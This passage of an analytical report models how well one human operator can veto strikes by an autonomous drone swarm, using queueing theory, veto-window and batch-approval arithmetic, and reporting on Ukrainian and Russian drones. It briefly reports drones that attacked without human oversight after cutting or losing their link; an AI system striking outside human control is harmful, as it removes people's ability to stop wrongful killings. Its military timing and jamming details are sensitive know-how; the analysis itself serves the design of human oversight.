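Doubling the window nearly eliminates unreviewed announcements with 30 drones but barely reduces them with 120. At a load of 2, two minutes of review work arrive every minute, so the operator can review at most half of the announcements, whatever the window. A longer window lets him catch up after a busy spell, but with 120 drones, work keeps arriving faster than he can review it. Reducing the unreviewed share to 1% would require a window of about 75 seconds at a load of 0.5, two and a half minutes at 0.8, and 16 and a half minutes at 1.

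If the operator still recognises 70% of the errors he reviews and 95% of his objections take effect, as in the earlier example, the effective veto probability with a 30-second window is 0.60 for 30 drones, 0.50 for 60 and 0.32 for 120. Rushing would probably lower the last two figures.

### Where the model may be wrong

Some evidence suggests that people hit a ceiling of this kind. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, asked people to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. Each judgement took 9 to 15 seconds, and each two-minute round contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The results roughly fitted a simple model in which a person classifies ten objects carefully and leaves the rest. The researchers discarded data from 10 of the 28 participants, who had completed less than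 55% of their tasks, so a typical person may well have a lower ceiling.

The assumption about review times matters more for small swarms than for large ones. Bocquet concludes that the spread of service times has little effect in this kind of queue. That is true of the share of announcements the operator reviews, which with 30 drones would rise from 90% to 97% if every review took exactly 10 seconds. But the unreviewed share would fall from 10% to 3%, a large difference for the people those strikes would hit. If nine reviews in ten took 8 seconds and the tenth took 28, the unreviewed share would be about 5%, according to an approximation by De Kok and Tijms that Bocquet reproduces. With 120 drones, about half of the strikes go unreviewed under all three patterns of review times.

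The model also counts reviews that start in time but finish too late. Barrer considered a stricter case, in which a customer leaves when his time is up even if the clerk is already serving him. Under that rule, the unreviewed shares with a 30-second window are 13%, 25% and 51%, so the averages hardly change.

Doubtful announcements, however, are much less likely than average to be reviewed in time. Even with 30 drones, the operator is busy with something else almost half the time, so he has only about a 60% chance of finishing a 28-second review before the strike. If most wrongful engagements are doubtful ones, the chance of reviewing a wrongful engagement in time is closer to 60% than to the 90% for all announcements.

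### The largest swarm for one operator

A commander who has chosen a tolerable load can work out how many drones one operator can supervise:

drones = tolerable load × seconds between one drone's announcements / review time

At a load of 0.5, the limit is 30 drones if each drone makes one announcement every 600 seconds and each review takes 10 seconds. If a review takes 30 seconds, the limit falls to 10 drones.

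If each review took 30 seconds, though, even 10 drones would be too many with a 30-second window. The review would fill the whole window, so every announcement that arrived while the operator was busy would go unreviewed. By the formula, that is one third of announcements. To keep the share at 10%, the window would have to grow with the review time, to 90 seconds.

It may therefore be better to start from the share of unreviewed strikes that the commander is prepared to accept. With 10-second reviews, the largest swarms are:

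| Unreviewed share, at most | Drones, 30-second window | Drones, 60-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 22 |
| 5% | 17 | 41 |
| 10% | 29 | 52 |
| 25% | 60 | 75 |

If nearly every strike must be reviewed, one operator can handle surprisingly few drones. With a 30-second window and no more than 1% of strikes going unreviewed, the limit is four drones, which keep the operator busy about 7% of the time. A commander might find it hard to justify a person who seems to do nothing for most of his shift, and long idle periods bring the problems of attention described earlier. But the operator needs that idle time to be able to start promptly on the next announcement.

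### Waiting that a queue doesn't count

The size formula resembles one that robotics researchers call fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from this version:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1. For a drone that needs 10 seconds of attention in every 600, fan-out is 590 / 10 + 1, or 60. With 60 drones, the running example has a load of 1 and a quarter of the strikes go unreviewed, so fan-out is an upper limit and a poor target.

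Cummings and Mitchell argue that the formula overestimates capacity because it leaves out waiting time. They add waiting time to interaction time, so an extra 10 seconds of waiting in the example would cut fan-out from 60 to about 30. When they included the waiting measured in the busy sessions of their MAUVE experiment, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The fall was smallest under management by exception, but it was still 36% even though the computer did the arming and firing.

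Vehicles waited mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. They waited an average of 264 seconds for this reason, and 35 seconds in a queue while he was busy with another vehicle. These figures seem to be totals for a session, and they come from only 12 people. Still, unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting in quiet sessions and 72% in busy ones.

The queue formula assumes that a free operator starts on the next announcement immediately. If he is sometimes idle during a countdown, more strikes go unreviewed than the formula predicts. An announcement with an alarm and a countdown is easier to notice than an aircraft circling in the wrong place, so the loss may be smaller for a veto than in MAUVE. If the same 36% loss applied, the limit of 30 drones would fall to 19.

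Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That is a reason not to plan for a load near 1, even if the window is long enough to absorb the queue.

### The cost of switching

An operator who turns from a truck on a bridge to a van in a village needs a moment to understand the new scene. Cummings and Mitchell call this adjustment cognitive reorientation. They couldn't measure it, because their software recorded when an operator turned to an aircraft but not when he understood its situation. Xu and colleagues describe a related difficulty in larger fleets, where operators must switch between single drones and the goals of the whole mission.

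If switching adds five seconds to every ten-second review, the load from 30 drones rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the longest useful wait falls from 20 seconds to 15. Together these changes raise the unreviewed share from 10% to 26%, about as much as doubling the swarm would.

The software could reduce how often the operator has to switch attention by showing announcements from the same street one after another, but the veto window for an urgent announcement from elsewhere might then expire. Letting one decision cover several strikes would reduce switching further, but each strike would get less scrutiny.

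### Which announcement to review first

If every announcement has the same window, the oldest also has the nearest deadline. The formula assumes that announcements are taken in this order, and there is a good mathematical case for it. Moyal (2007), in *Convex comparison of service disciplines in real time queues*, reports that taking the nearest deadline first minimises the chance that a customer is lost before service begins. According to *Fluid limits of G/G/1+G queues under the non-preemptive earliest-deadline-first discipline* (2013), Panwar, Towsley and Wolf proved a similar result for queues with random arrivals, provided that the clerk never idles while customers wait and never interrupts a service.

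Reviewing the oldest announcement first and reviewing the one with the nearest deadline first can differ when veto windows vary in length. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds per review and becomes free at second 10. One announcement arrived at second 0 with a 60-second window, and another at second 3 with a 20-second window. If he takes the oldest first, he finishes it at second 20 and has only three seconds left for the other. If he takes the nearest deadline first, he can review both.

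When announcements arrive faster than the operator can review them, taking the oldest first can work badly, because he is always reviewing the one about to expire and often runs out of time before he finishes. With 120 drones, a 30-second window and reviews of exactly 10 seconds, he would complete only about 20% of the reviews in time. If he skipped every announcement he no longer had time to review, he would complete about 49%. Bocquet calls an operator who always takes the oldest first a "dumb server" and points out that an intelligent one would change the order. The software can remove announcements from the list once too little time remains to review them, but it should still record that nobody reviewed them.

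Another option is to take the newest announcement first, which gives each review nearly the whole window. *On The Waiting Time for A M/M/1 Queue with Impatience* (Wang and Wu, 2017) analyses this order as a model of how people answer letters. Darwin answered 32% of his letters and Einstein 24%. If each used all the time he had set aside for letters, they arrived about three times as fast as Darwin could answer them and about four times as fast as Einstein could. An overloaded operator who takes the newest first has enough time for a doubtful case if he opens it at all, but an announcement he doesn't open quickly will probably never be opened.

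Picking at random is slightly worse than taking the oldest first, according to Bocquet, who cites Barrer's work. *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks* (1957), a companion paper by Barrer, covers the random case.

These comparisons mostly count reviews, but some reviews matter more than others. In a second experiment, Kaza and colleagues had software sort batches of 30 radar objects and send some of them to a person. Under one rule, the software sent seven at random. Under the other, it ranked every object by how much a human judgement would reduce the expected penalty for errors, and sent those at the top, rarely more than nine. The second rule led to clearly lower penalties among the 14 participants whose data they kept. But random choice is an easy rule to beat, and they didn't test the ranking against reviewing the object with the nearest deadline first.

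For a veto, the equivalent priority would be:

priority = chance that the strike is wrongful × harm if it is × chance that the operator would notice

Suppose the operator is equally likely to notice an error in either of two strikes. The first has a 20% chance of being wrongful and would kill one person. The second has a 2% chance but would kill 30 people in a clinic. The expected harm is 0.2 deaths for the first and 0.6 for the second, so he should start with the second, even though the classifier is more confident about it.

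This order would probably save the most lives if the software's estimates are roughly right. But when there are too many announcements to review, it has the same weakness as a filter based on confidence scores, because the classifier's confident errors go to the bottom of the list. Designers could reserve some reviews, say one in five, for announcements picked at random. This would catch only a few of those errors, but the commander would learn that they exist.

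### Announcements that arrive together

Arrivals are random if they come from many independent sources, as Bocquet notes, and even random arrivals tend to cluster. The drones in a swarm are not independent, because they fly to the same village, see the same convoy and share what they find. Stored announcements may also arrive all at once after a break in the radio link, and an enemy could cause bursts on purpose.

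The average load doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose every review takes 10 seconds, the window is 30 seconds and the announcements in each group arrive at once. Groups of three every minute, four every 80 seconds, six every two minutes and 12 every four minutes all produce a load of 0.5, but the operator misses none of the announcements in the first case, 25% in the second, 50% in the third and 75% in the fourth. A longer window does help here, because he has time to catch up between groups. With a two-minute window, he would miss none in any of the four cases.

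Bursts may also make each review worse. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people seven-second clips of a simulated swarm in which one drone vanished, and asked them its colour. In the second of their two studies, with 18 participants, people were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight drones than when its size had stayed the same. After small decreases, participants tended to report a higher workload than if the size hadn't changed, so the strain of a busy period may continue after it ends. The queue formula doesn't account for either the lower accuracy or the lingering strain, though the studies were small and naming a missing drone's colour is very different from judging a strike.

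Busy spells can also last for minutes. In the OFFSET trial with more than 100 robots, the longest overload in one part of a mission lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. At three announcements a minute, about 11 would arrive in that time. An operator with a veto would have to judge each one, which the person in that trial did not have to do.

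### More reviewers, shorter reviews or fewer announcements

A second operator helps a great deal if both work from one list. *The M/M/n+G Queue* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2007) gives formulas for any number of servers (here, operators). With 60 drones and a 30-second window, one operator leaves 25% of announcements unreviewed. Two operators with 30 drones each leave 10%, but two who share a list of all 60 leave 2.3%, because neither sits idle while the other falls behind. With 120 drones, two operators on a shared list leave 15% unreviewed and three leave 2%. The software must keep two operators from opening the same announcement, and each operator will know less about any one drone.

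Instead of sharing the list, a second operator could also review every announcement. With 30 drones, sharing the list raises the effective veto probability only from 0.60 to 0.66, because most of the loss comes from errors that the operator sees but doesn't recognise. If both operators review everything and miss errors independently, the probability rises to about 0.82. The true gain is smaller because both operators see the same blurred picture and fall behind in the same bursts, so they will tend to miss the same errors. A second review is probably still more useful than a shared list for a small swarm, but sharing probably helps more when there are too many announcements for one operator to review.

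Operators can also spend less time on each announcement. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) treats this as a trade-off between the quality of one decision and the value lost while other decisions wait. If the operator of 60 drones cuts his reviews from 10 seconds to 5, the unreviewed share falls from 25% to 2%. If he recognised 70% of the errors he reviewed before, he now catches more errors overall as long as he still recognises at least 54%. It is doubtful that he could, given how long even a short announcement takes to read.

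The remaining option is to slow the swarm down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns AI agents in organisations, recommends setting a capacity for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, adding delay, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a model by Savla and Frazzoli in which an operator's speed depends on how busy he has recently been. In the model, giving him a new task only when his recent workload is below a threshold achieves the highest rate of tasks he can sustain.

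A swarm could follow the same rule by delaying some announcements, as long as each target's veto clock starts only when the operator receives its announcement. For the convoy, it could send one announcement every 10 seconds instead of 12 at once. The operator would then have time to review them all, but the last strike would begin 140 seconds, rather than 30, after the swarm found the convoy.

If the window still expires before the operator reviews an announcement, the system can hold fire by default. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires an agent not to act when no operator can respond while the action is still reversible. With 120 drones and a 30-second window, this default would prevent about 373 strikes an hour, including many lawful ones. The commander would then have little reason to send so many drones with only one operator.

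## Window length and fleeting targets

Holding fire or lengthening the window gives the operator more time to catch an error, but it also gives the target more time to leave. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, defines dwell time as how long a target is expected to stay in one place. A drone can follow a moving truck, so for a swarm it makes more sense to measure how long the target stays where a drone can strike it. The manual also lists "identifiable time", which ends when nobody can tell the target from the objects around it. A rocket launcher that joins a line of ordinary trucks may still be in range, but the operator may not know which vehicle is the launcher.

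Suppose a target is equally likely to leave in any given second, however long it has already stayed. Dwell times then follow an exponential distribution. If the drone is already in position and strikes as soon as the window closes:

share of targets lost = 1 − exp(−window / mean dwell time)

With a mean dwell time of 60 seconds, a 10-second window loses 15% of targets, a 30-second window 39% and a 60-second window 63%. With a mean of ten minutes, the 30-second window loses only 5%. A commander willing to lose a tenth of his targets needs a mean dwell time about ten times the window.

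Real targets may follow a different pattern. Suppose a launcher crew always needs five minutes to set up, fire and drive away. A swarm that finds the launcher as it arrives can wait out a two-minute veto window and still strike, but a swarm that finds it four minutes later will miss it, because the launcher leaves before the window closes.

### The best length

The table below applies the 60-second mean to the running example of 180 announcements an hour, one in 50 of them wrongful. It assumes that mistaken targets leave as quickly as real ones and that the operator never vetoes a lawful strike. As before, he recognises 70% of the errors he reviews, and 95% of his objections take effect. The longer windows help because the share of announcements that go unreviewed falls from a third at 10 seconds to 2% at 60.

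| Window | Effective veto probability | Lawful strikes an hour | Wrongful strikes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.44 | 149 | 1.7 |
| 30 seconds | 0.60 | 107 | 0.9 |
| 60 seconds | 0.65 | 65 | 0.5 |

Lengthening the window from 10 to 30 seconds gives up 42 lawful strikes an hour and prevents about 0.8 wrongful ones. It is worth doing only if a wrongful strike counts at least 50 times as much as a lawful one. Going from 30 to 60 seconds gives up another 42 and prevents only about 0.4, so the weight would have to be about 100. More generally, the commander should add a second to the window as long as:

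weight of a wrongful strike × wrongful strikes prevented > lawful strikes lost

The best window length is the one at which the two sides are equal. If a wrongful strike counts more than about 150 times as much as a lawful one, no window makes this swarm worth using, because the operator fails to stop a third of the errors even with unlimited time.

A weight of 50 can be reasonable because a strike on a bus can kill dozens of people, while a lawful strike may destroy only an empty truck. The weight should also depend on what a lost target would have done. Losing a launcher that is about to fire on a town is much worse than losing a supply truck that another drone can hit tomorrow.

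Part of the fall in wrongful strikes comes from mistaken targets driving away, not from the veto. If all the mistaken targets were stationary, such as houses, there would still be 1.3 wrongful strikes an hour with the 60-second window.

### Does speed require short windows?

The military case for short windows rests on three premises:

1. Important targets are exposed only briefly.
2. A delay of a few seconds often decides whether a strike succeeds.
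3. An enemy who acts at machine speed forces everyone else to act as quickly.

Some targets are fleeting. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of an enemy leader leaving a compound, and says the whole targeting process may have to take only minutes. But it also notes that people use the label "time-sensitive" for important targets that aren't fleeting, such as a headquarters, and warns that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike. A commander who sets a short window for every "time-sensitive" target would make this mistake.

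Even for fleeting targets, much of the thinking can happen in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require planners to anticipate time-sensitive targets, such as mobile ballistic missiles, which are normally "known but not located". The operator then has to judge only whether this is the expected launcher and who is standing next to it. But public doctrine doesn't show how many targets would disappear within 30 seconds, and the more detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

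In Ukraine, many targets last much longer than a minute. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes an operator of long-range drones whose mission plans run to 15 or 20 pages. A 30-second delay makes no difference to an attack on an oil refinery. Trucks on supply roads move, but one driving at 60 kilometres an hour along 20 kilometres of watched road is exposed for 20 minutes, and a faster drone can follow it.

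How much a veto window affects the outcome depends on how long the other steps take. If the mean dwell time is ten minutes and the swarm needs ten minutes to get a drone to the target, it loses 63% of its targets without a window and 65% with a 30-second one. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that cheap drones and AI have cut the time from detection to strike from days to minutes. The window will matter more as the other steps get faster, and it matters most when an armed drone is already overhead.

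Other improvements can more than make up for the targets lost during a veto window. According to CSIS, drones that steer themselves to the target hit it about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones without this guidance. If 39% of targets are lost during the window and a guided drone hits 75% of the rest, it still hits about 46% overall, roughly three times the rate for drones without guidance. The commander can therefore accept a window that would have left the older drones with too few hits, though it still lowers the hit rate.

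The premise about the enemy's tempo is much stronger in defence than in attack, because the attacker sets the pace. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without human approval for each shot. A defender may have even less time against a missile. The article distinguishes such defence from slower, high-stakes decisions, for which it supports keeping a human in the loop.

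An attacker can usually choose when to strike. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) describes a Ukrainian crew that sends Hornet strike drones on "free hunt" patrols along Russian supply roads. When one drone hits its target, the next is already in the air or ready for launch. Waiting 30 seconds to strike a supply truck doesn't make the truck more dangerous. But the crew still faces some time pressure, because Russian air defences hunt the drones and waiting drains their batteries.

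Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues more broadly that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. That may well be true, but the article also warns that this could cause rapid, software-driven escalation, which is a reason to slow down. The article starts from a Ukrainian drone developer's unconfirmed claim that ten drones cut their communications in a test around mid-2024 and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

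Some people also argue for doing without review because there are too many targets. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which raises the worry that people will approve its output without checking it. Reviewing 12,000 detections at 10 seconds each would take about 33 hours, less than one person's working week. At a minute each, it would take 200 hours, or five people working 40-hour weeks. Bursts of detections and night shifts would require more staff, but the weekly total doesn't make review impossible.

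The pace of strikes is lower still. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, attributes that figure, which covers three months, to a defence source. That is about 110 a day, or one every 13 minutes across the whole army. By comparison, the single operator in the running example receives an announcement every 20 seconds.

### When the radio link fails first

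The operator's radio link may fail before the target disappears. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. It also describes signal delays of two to three seconds for drone pilots. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

The Hornet drone may leave an operator little time to veto an attack. In *American Hornet*, Shumlianskyi (2026) estimates that it acquires a target at an average distance of 300 to 500 metres, cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour, and dives at up to 200. His figures are approximate because he draws on Russian analyses of wreckage and media reports. At these distances and speeds, the drone takes between 5 and 18 seconds to go from acquisition to impact. If it announced its attack on acquisition and flew straight in, it would hit the target before a 30-second veto window closed.

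If the Hornet acquires a truck from 500 metres and a jammer covers the last 300, the link lasts for only 200 metres of flight, or 4 to 7 seconds. After the signal delay, the operator has one to five seconds to act, too short for a ten-second review.

The usable veto window is never longer than the remaining life of the link minus the signal delay. If the countdown continues after that and the system proceeds by default, the strike goes ahead whether or not the operator presses the veto button.

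Larger jammers could cut the operator's link for a whole window. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports a Ukrainian expert's estimate that one Russian system could disrupt Starlink, the satellite internet service, over 20 square kilometres. If that area is a circle with the target at its centre, the drone flies the last 2.5 kilometres without a link. At the Hornet's cruising speed, this takes about 80 seconds, so a 30-second window could open and close without the operator seeing the announcement. But these jammers don't always work, and they are expensive targets themselves.

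In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, a former Ukrainian drone operator says that pilots often lose the signal to jamming shortly before impact. The article adds that the link can also fail without jamming, because a steep dive can break the Starlink connection. The problem persisted in late October 2026, when Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* reported that it also affected interceptors.

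Ukrainian crews deal with this by deciding early. The Hornet operator whom Okunev watched confirmed a target and placed a cursor over it, and the drone then completed the attack by itself. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that this kind of guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. This practice is management by consent, and the operator consents while the link still works. A veto scheme could likewise close its window before the drone enters the jammed area. An unreliable link is therefore a reason for an earlier window, but not necessarily a shorter one.

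The alternative is to let the drone choose a target after it loses the link. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of such a drone. If the account is right, nobody could have vetoed its choice of target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

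### Ways to soften the trade

The simplest way to give the operator more time is to announce the engagement while the drone is still on its way. Suppose the flight takes 40 seconds and the mean dwell time is again 60 seconds. The swarm loses 69% of its targets if the drone waits out a 30-second window before it sets off, but only 49% if the window runs during the flight, the same as with no window. However, the operator's last chance to object then comes ten seconds before impact. Another drone also has to supply imagery of the target, because an attacker like the Hornet can't acquire it from that far away.

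The commander can also vary the window by type of target and place. Suppose half of the targets are launchers with a mean dwell time of one minute, and half are supply depots with a mean of one hour. A 30-second window for both loses 20% of all targets. If launchers get 10 seconds and depots get two minutes, the loss falls to 9%, and the operator has much longer to study the depots. But the software chooses the window based on its own label for the target. If it mistakes a farm truck for a launcher, the truck gets the short window, so the error itself shortens the time the operator has to catch it. A rule based on place avoids some of this problem, since it is usually clear whether the swarm is over a town.

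Holding fire only in doubtful cases limits the delay to the announcements that seem to need it. Suppose the swarm uses a 10-second window but holds fire for the one announcement in ten that it rates as doubtful, and the operator takes a minute to answer each of those. It would lose 20% of its targets, about half as many as with a 30-second window for every announcement. However, when the classifier is confident but wrong, the operator still has only 10 seconds to veto. An enemy could also try to create doubt. Okunev reports that Russian troops paint vehicles with black and white stripes to confuse the Hornet's AI. The crew implied that the stripes don't work, but under this rule, stripes that only lowered the confidence score enough to trigger a hold would gain the vehicle a minute.

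Waiting is less likely to lose the target if a drone keeps watching it, because the drone can follow a truck that drives off. With three announcements a minute and a 30-second window, an average of 1.5 targets are waiting at any time, so watching them would occupy only 1.5 of the 30 drones. The loss of surprise may be a bigger problem. Shumlianskyi notes that the Hornet's quiet approach gives people little time to react, while a drone that circles for 30 seconds gives them longer to notice it and hide or shoot. The watching drone may also lose the truck under trees. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a target may have to be identified again after such a break. A veto scheme should then announce the target again and start a new window.

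Finally, the system can allow recall until a stated moment during the attack, which must come before the link fails. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the drone dives at 200 kilometres an hour and the recall order takes three seconds to arrive, the operator must send it at least eight seconds before impact. A late recall may also waste the drone, but this is a small loss compared with a wrongful strike. Shumlianskyi cites an estimated cost of less than €5,000 for a Hornet.

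The more serious drawback is the demand on the operator's time. If he watches each approach for an extra 10 seconds in case he has to recall the drone, his load in the running example rises from 0.5 to 1, and he has no spare time for the next announcement.

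## Approving many engagements in one decision

An operator who can't keep up with single announcements could decide on several engagements at once, which is called batch approval. In the running example, a swarm of 120 drones sends 20 announcements every 100 seconds. If the operator reviews all 20 as a batch in 30 seconds, his load falls from 2 to 0.3, but he then has an average of only 1.5 seconds for each strike.

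Grouping appeals to swarm designers for the same reason. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending one command to many robots cuts the average time an operator spends on each, so the operator can command more of them. *GURU* (2026) recommends that the human stop piloting continuously and instead set the mission's intent and constraints, handle exceptions and authorise actions. It notes that the OFFSET programme considered teams of up to 250 robots, far too many for one person to direct individually.

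### Lists, rules and waves

Batch approval can take at least three forms, and the human decides something different in each:

| Form | What the human decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| List | The swarm may strike each of these identified targets | Which drone strikes which target, and when |
| Rule | The swarm may strike any target of a certain class in this area during this period | Which objects belong to the class, and so what to strike |
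| Wave | Not to stop a group of strikes that the swarm has put together | The targets, the grouping and the timing |

The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a Ukrainian system, Pasika, whose drones fly to an area and circle there until they receive an order to strike targets that the operator has identified. The operator in the three-drone test in Florida also picked every target. The phrase "specific target groups" in the 2023 US directive may cover lists of targets chosen in this way.

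A list is the closest of the three to individual approval, provided the operator has looked at every item. It can still go wrong after approval. According to The Straits Times, Russian V2U drones have differently coloured wings, which can show their order of attack. If one drone misses, the next takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and draw others after it.

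A Swedish test in early 2026 came closer to a rule, though it used only one drone. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, and other reporters say that people drew the map and set the mission's limits. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that someone pressed a button to start the system. The drone then searched for about 200 seconds, ranked what it found and dropped an explosive on the top-ranked object, an armoured engineering vehicle. A pilot stood by as a failsafe. The software, not a person, identified this object as the kind of vehicle that people had chosen to attack.

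With a wave, the screen might show 20 strikes, one countdown and one veto button. If the operator does nothing, all 20 go ahead.

### The chance of an error in a batch

If a share p of announcements is wrongful and the errors are independent, a batch of n engagements contains at least one wrongful strike with this probability:

P(at least one wrongful) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of announced strikes are wrongful, the probability that a batch contains at least one wrongful strike is 10% for a batch of five, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. A batch of 35 or more is more likely than not to contain one.

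A thousand announcements contain 20 wrongful ones on average, however the software groups them. But an operator who accepts every batch of 20 as "all sound" is wrong a third of the time.

Batching could help the operator a little, because he may look harder if he expects an error in every third batch rather than in every fiftieth announcement. But he then has to find the error among 20 pictures.

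The errors may also be correlated. If the classifier mistakes one farm truck for a military one, it will probably do the same with the other 19 in the convoy. In the extreme case, the targets in a batch are either all lawful or all wrongful. Only 2% of batches then contain an error, and one veto stops 20 wrongful strikes without losing a lawful one. A single veto button works well in that case but very badly when only one target in the batch is wrongful.

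### One doubtful target among twenty

Suppose a wave contains 20 targets that the swarm has labelled as rocket launchers. The operator is satisfied with 19 of them, but the fourteenth might be a water tanker, and he sees a 25% chance that striking it would be wrongful. As in the earlier example, a wrongful strike counts as much as 50 lawful ones.

If he can stop that one strike, he should, because he avoids an expected loss of 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 and gives up only 0.75 of a lawful strike. If he can stop only the whole wave, he gives up 19.75 lawful strikes to avoid the same loss of 12.5, so by the same calculation he should let the attack on the possible tanker go ahead.

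More generally, if the other strikes are sound and W is the weight of a wrongful strike, an objection is worthwhile when:

chance that the doubtful strike is wrongful > n / (W + 1)

The doubt the operator needs to make an objection worthwhile therefore rises in proportion to the size of the batch. With a weight of 50, it is 2% for a single strike and 39% for a batch of 20. With more than 50 targets, an objection is never worthwhile, even if he is certain that one of them is a tanker carrying drinking water.

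No operator will do this calculation during a countdown. But he knows his commander may ask why 19 launchers got away, which pushes him toward the same choice.

The law doesn't allow such a trade when the operator knows that the target is civilian. ICRC (2020) describes the duty to direct attacks only against military objectives as absolute and "not subject to feasibility". So if he recognises the tanker and has only one button, he has to stop all 20 strikes. A designer who gives him only that button forces him to give up the other 19 strikes to obey the law.

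An objection loses fewer strikes if the swarm can immediately announce the other 19 again. With a mean dwell time of 60 seconds, the swarm would lose about seven or eight of them during a second 30-second window, and the doubt the operator needs to justify objecting falls from 39% to 17%. With a mean dwell time of ten minutes, it falls to 4%, almost as low as for a single strike.

### Keeping exceptions possible

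If the operator can remove one target while the other strikes go ahead, the doubt needed to justify removing it returns to 2%, but he still doesn't have time to find the doubtful target. With ten-second reviews and a 30-second window, he can properly examine only three of the 20.

The order of the batch therefore matters a great deal. If he examines three strikes at random, he reaches 15% of the wrongful ones. With the earlier figures for recognition and for objections that take effect, the effective veto probability is only 0.10. If the software instead puts the worst cases first, such as the strike nearest to a clinic, and the top three contain 60% of the wrongful strikes, the probability rises to 0.40. The 60% is invented, and a real ranking would do worse when the software hasn't detected the clinic.

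Designers could also take doubtful cases out of the batch and announce them separately. Suppose the software sets aside the most doubtful fifth of all announcements, and these include 80% of the wrongful ones. About 0.5% of the rest would then be wrongful, so the chance that a batch of 20 contains an error would fall from 33% to about 10%. But errors that the classifier makes with high confidence would stay in the batches, where the operator has the least time for each strike.

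A cap on batch size works well with this. If the commander wants at most one batch in ten to contain a wrongful announcement, the cap must be five when 2% of announcements are wrongful, but can be 21 when 0.5% are. The cap helps mainly because each objection holds up fewer valid engagements. It won't help if the swarm sends four batches of five in the time it used to send one batch of 20.

Grouping similar targets should make one that doesn't belong easier to see. A water tanker stands out among 19 launchers in open fields, but is harder to spot in a mixture of trucks, boats and houses, where the operator has to judge each picture separately. However, the software groups targets by its own labels. If it mistakes a type of farm truck for a launcher, a batch of those trucks will look uniform even though every target in it is wrong.

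### What operators neglect when they manage teams

Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, report four relevant experiments with 80 people in total. They distinguish attending to robots one after another from giving a plan to a whole group, which they call "playbook" management after the plays of a sports team. None of the experiments involved approving strikes.

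In one experiment, 23 people guided three simulated robots to goals that appeared at random places. Goodrich and colleagues expected participants to attend to the robots in turn. When the surroundings were complex and the robots needed a lot of steering, people switched to what the researchers call a "zone defense". They spread the robots out, guided each one to nearby goals and ignored goals far from any robot. They did better than the researchers' model had predicted, so neglecting some goals was a sensible way to cope.

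An operator with a large batch might cope in the same way, by checking the cluster of targets in the middle of the map and ignoring the one at the edge. An ignored goal in the experiment stayed where it was, but in a wave with one countdown, the swarm strikes the ignored target along with the others.

People also don't always use group commands when they have them. In another experiment, 11 people directed three robots that had to tag three opponents, and a game of Tetris interrupted them at random. One command moved the whole team, but very few people used it when the robots stopped after carrying it out. Those who did performed well while watching and badly while playing Tetris. More people used the command when the robots found something to do by themselves afterwards.

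The best evidence for making one decision for a whole group comes from an experiment in which 30 people planned how three robots should cross dangerous ground and arrive at a set time. With one display, they changed the paths of individual robots on a map, while with others they chose among arrival times or levels of risk for the team and the software worked out the paths. People found the map significantly harder to use, and the plans they made with it exposed the robots to more risk. They were faster with the map only when some regions were forbidden.

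Goodrich and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes better for the operator to set the qualities of a plan than to control each robot. That is plausible for routes and timing. But the software in this experiment knew the true risks, and none of the three destinations was a mistake. The people who worked without the map didn't need it for their task, but an operator with a veto may need it to see the clinic.

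Their remaining experiment, with 16 people, suggests a problem with long-running rules. When a robot could follow a series of waypoints by itself, people turned to arithmetic problems and took longer to notice that it had stopped. An alarm removed the difference, but a swarm that wrongly applied a rule to a bus would not set off an alarm.

### What counts as one attack

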